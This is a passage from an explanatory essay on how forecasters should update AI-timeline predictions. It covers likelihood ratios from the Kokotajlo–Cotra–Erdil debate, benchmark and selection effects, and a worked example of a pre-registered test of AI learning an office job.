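Each answer assumes that all the earlier stages have happened, so we can multiply the ratios. The product for the first four stages is 9 for Kokotajlo, 12 for Cotra and 6.7 for Erdil. If Erdil had started at Kokotajlo's 50% and kept his own ratios, he would have reached 87% at stage four, compared with Kokotajlo's 90%. The three disagreed much more about the starting probability than about how much these events would change it.

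At stage five, Erdil's odds go from 0.43 to 19, a ratio of 44, while Cotra's go from 3 to 6.7, a ratio of 2.2. Erdil took the stage to mean that AGI already existed, which was nearly the same as the event he was forecasting. If he had taken it to mean that the AI was doing only the research, his ratio would be close to one, and he would stay at about 30%. If he thought the two readings equally likely, he would move to about 62%, a ratio of roughly four.

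Ratios calculated from probabilities this close to certainty also depend heavily on rounding. If Erdil had answered 90% instead of 95%, his ratio would have been 21, and with 98% it would have been 114.

A result can also count for less when it is described vaguely. Erdil had said he would change his forecast substantially if an AI learned an unseen type of game within an hour. Yet his ratio for stage three, in which a model plays some games decently on the first try, was only 1.3. The scenario didn't specify how unfamiliar the games were, so they could have closely resembled the model's training data.

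The answers also limit the probability each debater could have given the scenario. Cotra's rise from 20% to 75% is consistent only if she gave the first four stages at most a 27% chance of happening on schedule (20/75 ≈ 0.27). With a higher chance, her average probability after finding out whether they did would exceed the 20% she started with. The limit is 56% for Kokotajlo and 20% for Erdil.

Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and about a year ahead of his median. He has since written that some of the stages came true a few months late and that AI had reached roughly stage four. In 2023 he had expected that, once AI reached that stage, he would give AGI by 2027 a 90% chance. But in April 2026 the AI Futures Project put his median for an Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone than AGI, at mid-2028, which implies less than even odds of AGI by 2027.

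The delay explains part of the difference, because reaching a stage late is evidence of slower progress. Reaching "roughly" stage four is also weaker evidence than reaching the stage Kokotajlo described. Kokotajlo described a general assistant that keeps learning new skills from its customers, whereas the continual learning Patel found at Cursor covers only suggested edits to code.

### When an ability isn't needed, or isn't enough

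How much a demonstration should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster thinks transformative AI requires. Suppose two people each give it a 20% chance of arriving by 2032, and an AI might show by the end of 2027 that it learns new jobs as quickly as a person does.

| | Thinks quick learning is necessary | Thinks direct training is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the demonstration if transformative AI arrives by 2032 | 80% | 50% |
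| Chance of it otherwise | 20% | 40% |
| Forecast after a demonstration | 50% | 24% |
| Forecast without one | 6% | 17% |

Both are consistent, though they would react very differently to the same news. Someone who considers an ability necessary also has to change their forecast a lot in the other direction if the ability fails to appear. Patel would be inconsistent if he treated quick learning as a reason to expect transformative AI much sooner but didn't count its continued absence against early dates.

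In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra now predicts that AI will first overtake human researchers, and that the resulting systems will then learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than current systems need. If an AI matched human learning efficiency before research was largely automated, that would be earlier than she expects and a reason to shorten her timeline. The absence of such an AI in 2027 would hardly change her forecast, because she doesn't expect one by then.

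A test can also provide too little evidence even if it measures something necessary. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations, and hundreds of experts helped to build it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) nevertheless argues that relying on complex benchmarks to anticipate automation is fundamentally flawed. High scores are likely both if AI is about to replace office workers and if it can do well-specified tasks but still struggles with the rest of the job, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

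### Missing, repeated and selected results

Cotra had expected that by the time AI could do programming tasks lasting over an hour, she would have an assistant that booked flights and restaurants well enough for her to use. She still had no such assistant when programmers had useful agents. In a comment on the debate about a year later, she counted this as at least some evidence for longer timelines.

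Kokotajlo gave almost no weight to the lack of widespread useful assistants in 2024. Their absence is evidence only for a forecaster whose model predicted them by then, and in a scenario he wrote in 2021, they became widespread only in 2026, a year or two before superintelligence. Cotra thought the disagreement came down to their underlying models of how the technology would develop.

Repeated successes are easy to overcount. Suppose three companies' models pass a test, and each pass alone would have a likelihood ratio of three. If the passes were independent, the combined ratio would be 27, which would raise a forecast from 20% to 87%. But the companies use similar methods and much of the same public data, so once one model passes, the others may be almost certain to pass too, whether or not transformative AI is near. In that case the combined ratio is still about three, and the forecast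 should rise only to 43%.

Agreement among forecasters has the same weakness. In an earlier comment on the debate, Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they understood the arguments and had more practical experience with AI. This is sensible, but it means her forecast and Greenblatt's aren't independent evidence.

Companies are also more likely to publicise their successes than their failures. Suppose a system that has really learned a skill passes a demonstration 60% of the time, and one that hasn't passes 5% of the time by luck. If the developer announces a single attempt in advance, a pass is 12 times as likely from a system with the skill as from one without it. If the developer makes 20 attempts and publishes only the successes, a system with the skill is almost certain to produce at least one, but a system without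 it has a 64% chance of doing so, and the ratio falls to about 1.6.

Results depend heavily on how many attempts must succeed for a task to count as solved. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks in at least one of six runs, but only four of them in all six. METR reports repeated runs, so readers can allow for this, but a company that showed only the best run would make the model look much more reliable.

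### From a capability to a date

A demonstration shows what AI can do now. To forecast a date from it, a forecaster also needs to know how much more capable AI must become and how fast it is improving. When Cotra made her Planned Obsolescence forecasts in January 2026, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Her later post gives doubling times measured over different periods, and each implies a different horizon a year later.

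| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In February, Opus 4.6 already reached about 12 hours, and she raised her year-end estimate to over 100. She concluded that her main mistake was relying on the seven-year trend when the previous year's trend would have been a better guide.

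But her forecast for the automation of AI research hardly changed. In January she had given a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters then told her this seemed a bit high, and after Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again. She still expected full automation to require much better research judgment and creativity, which the time horizon doesn't measure well. A large surprise on one measure can reasonably change a forecast of something else only slightly.

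She did see a way that long projects might become possible sooner than the trend suggests. Most long projects break down into pieces that take a few weeks. If AI could reliably do 80 hours of work at a time, some agents might divide up a project while others did the pieces. She doubted this would fully work, partly because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

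A forecast can depend as much on how its endpoint is defined as on the trend. Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median wait. She calls AI "adequate" in a field once it can make any progress there without people, even slowly, and says it reaches "parity" when it contributes more than people do. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and parity about two years after that. A single demonstration could be strong evidence that AI is close to adequacy but only weak evidence that it is close to parity.

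Forecasters also can't find the delay between two milestones by subtracting one median from the other. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for AI that outperforms the best human experts in remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but his post for Redwood Research puts the median time between the two milestones at about 1.75 years, assuming that parity comes before 2035. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and both chances push back the median date for the later one.

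Employers and industries then need time to use what AI can do, perhaps as long as the ten years that Erdil allowed for.

### What changed the debaters' minds

In 2023 Cotra said that extreme transfer would bring her timeline close to Kokotajlo's. But she changed her forecast about a year later because agents were improving almost twice as fast as she had expected at programming tasks that take a few hours, apparently with some practical benefit.

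Around the time of the debate, she started a grant programme for tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to reach near-perfect scores about two and a half years after the tests were published, roughly as long as it had taken for an earlier mathematics benchmark. Instead, they seemed on track to do so in one to one and a half years.

One reader questioned whether agents could do several hours of work. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, most models had failed almost every task that took people over 40 minutes. Another reader replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that a typical security worker would need much longer. If so, the same results could show that agents can do tasks that take a typical worker several hours, so Cotra's conclusion depends partly on whose times are used to measure task length.

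Greenblatt placed himself at the geometric mean of Cotra's 2023 forecast (13 years) and Kokotajlo's (4 years), or about seven years. Cotra said her timelines had become similar to his, though a little longer. Her forecast had therefore shortened by nearly half without the demonstration of transfer she had described.

Erdil cut his forecast from 40 years to 30 mostly because of faster growth in AI companies' revenue and faster progress in reasoning, so the unseen game didn't prompt this change either. In 2023 he thought one company might be earning $30 billion a year ten years later. By December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning at an annual rate of $30.5 billion, according to the figures Cotra used for her 2026 forecasts.

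Agents' ability to stay coherent over long tasks, plan and act independently was still improving at about the rate he had expected, so he didn't shorten his timeline by more. This is consistent with his original view. Revenue shows that AI is useful sooner than he thought, but he mainly doubted whether it would gain the abilities it still lacks to replace workers altogether.

Kokotajlo changed his forecast less. His median was still 2027 in early 2025, because faster progress by agents roughly balanced slower releases of large new models.

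| Forecaster | Forecast in 2023 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Remote jobs, 2027 | Automated Coder, mid-2028 (made in April 2026) |
| Cotra | Remote jobs, 2037 | Parity in AI research, early 2030 (made in 2026) |
| Erdil | Remote jobs, about 2065 | Remote jobs, about 2055 (made around early 2025) |

Only Erdil's two dates refer to the same milestone. Kokotajlo's second date is later than his first even though it is for an easier milestone, so his timeline has become longer since 2023. Cotra's has become shorter, but by less than the difference between her two dates in the table, because automating AI research is narrower than automating nearly all remote jobs.

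The debaters reasonably responded to evidence they hadn't named, since nobody can list every relevant result in advance. But people find evidence for a change more easily once they have decided to make it. Cotra's revision is more convincing because she can compare the agents' progress with the rate she had expected.

### Why forecasters move together

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks researchers who have published several forecasts under similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and several then moved them later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes similar swings in opinion, although by its account AI became a bit more useful every month.

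FutureSearch suspects that forecasters could have seen some of these changes coming, and points out that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update in. Strictly, the change they expect on average should be zero. The direction can still be quite predictable if a likely small move one way balances an unlikely large move the other way. For example, the forecaster at the start of this section had a 72% chance of lowering her probability from 20% to 11%, and a 28% chance of raising it to 43%.

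The rule also applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, not to the median arrival date. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, so her median is the start of 2036. If five years pass without AI arriving and she learns nothing else, her median will move to the middle of 2038. This change is predictable and doesn't mean she made a mistake.

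These qualifications don't explain why so many people moved their forecasts to earlier dates within the same few months of 2026. Most likely, they were all responding to the same few models, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from the models themselves.

### How far informed forecasts still differ

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

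An expert who held both of those median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, since half of 80% is 40%. Their median date would be later than 2050 once they included the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

The panel's demanding definition of AGI, which requires outperforming 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the experts and Cotra, since she expects parity by mid-2032 even in producing AI, including the physical work. The panel's median expert apparently expects much slower progress, or much less acceleration from automated research.

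A panellist who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2032 would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of nine to reach even odds. The first four stages of Kokotajlo's scenario would together have given him that much. One impressive demonstration is unlikely to settle a disagreement of this size.

Survey respondents are also predicting what the panel will later agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting when AGI will exist, because people can disagree about whether a given system is AGI. In January 2026, for example, Planned Obsolescence rejected the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Questions about a panel's future opinion are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the project, after readers found a framing error in one such question.

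Sometimes the disagreement is about whether something will happen at all. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could maintain itself and continue to grow if every person died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

### A record for one future demonstration

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by writing down in advance what would count as success and how much it would change her forecast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. She might therefore choose to test whether AI can learn a messy job by the end of 2027.

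Independent testers invent three small insurance offices, each with its own software, forms and customers. Many of the rules are unwritten, so a new worker learns them only when a colleague corrects a mistake. An AI and 20 experienced office workers each spend 40 working hours in every office. The AI may take notes or update its weights, but it may not practise outside those hours or cost more than a person.

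The AI passes in an office if it makes no more mistakes in its last eight hours than the median person does, and fewer than half as many as in its own first eight hours. A model that starts well but learns nothing will therefore fail. The AI must pass in at least two of the offices, on an attempt that the testers announce beforehand.

The forecaster then records her probabilities for when AI will be able to do 99% of the remote jobs that existed in 2023, and how likely she thinks a pass is in each case. The numbers here are illustrative.

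| When AI could do the jobs | Before the test | Chance of a pass | After a pass | After no pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2032 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 11% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 25% | 40% | 33% | 21% |
| 2041 to 2060 | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% |
| After 2060, or never | 30% | 10% | 10% | 39% |

She puts the chance of a pass at only 60% in the first row because developers might automate most jobs by training AI directly on each one. She puts it at 10% in the last row because an AI could learn office procedures quickly and still lack something else that many jobs need.

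She multiplies the first two percentages in each row and adds the products, which gives an overall 30% chance of a pass. She then divides each row's product by 30% to get the figure in the "After a pass" column. For the first row, 12% divided by 30% is 40%. A pass is 60% likely if AI can do the jobs by 2032 and 22.5% likely if it can't, so the likelihood ratio for the early date is about 2.7.

If she spreads the probability evenly within each row, her median is about 2045 before the test, about 2035 after a pass, and about 2053 without one. Her probability is spread thinly over the middle of the century, so even modest evidence, such as the lack of a pass, can move the median by years.

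She also records that a second pass by a closely related model will change her forecast very little. If the developer turns out to have trained the AI on copies of the offices, she will withdraw the update and wait for a new test. To forecast transformative AI itself, she would also need to estimate how long employers would take to put such systems to work.
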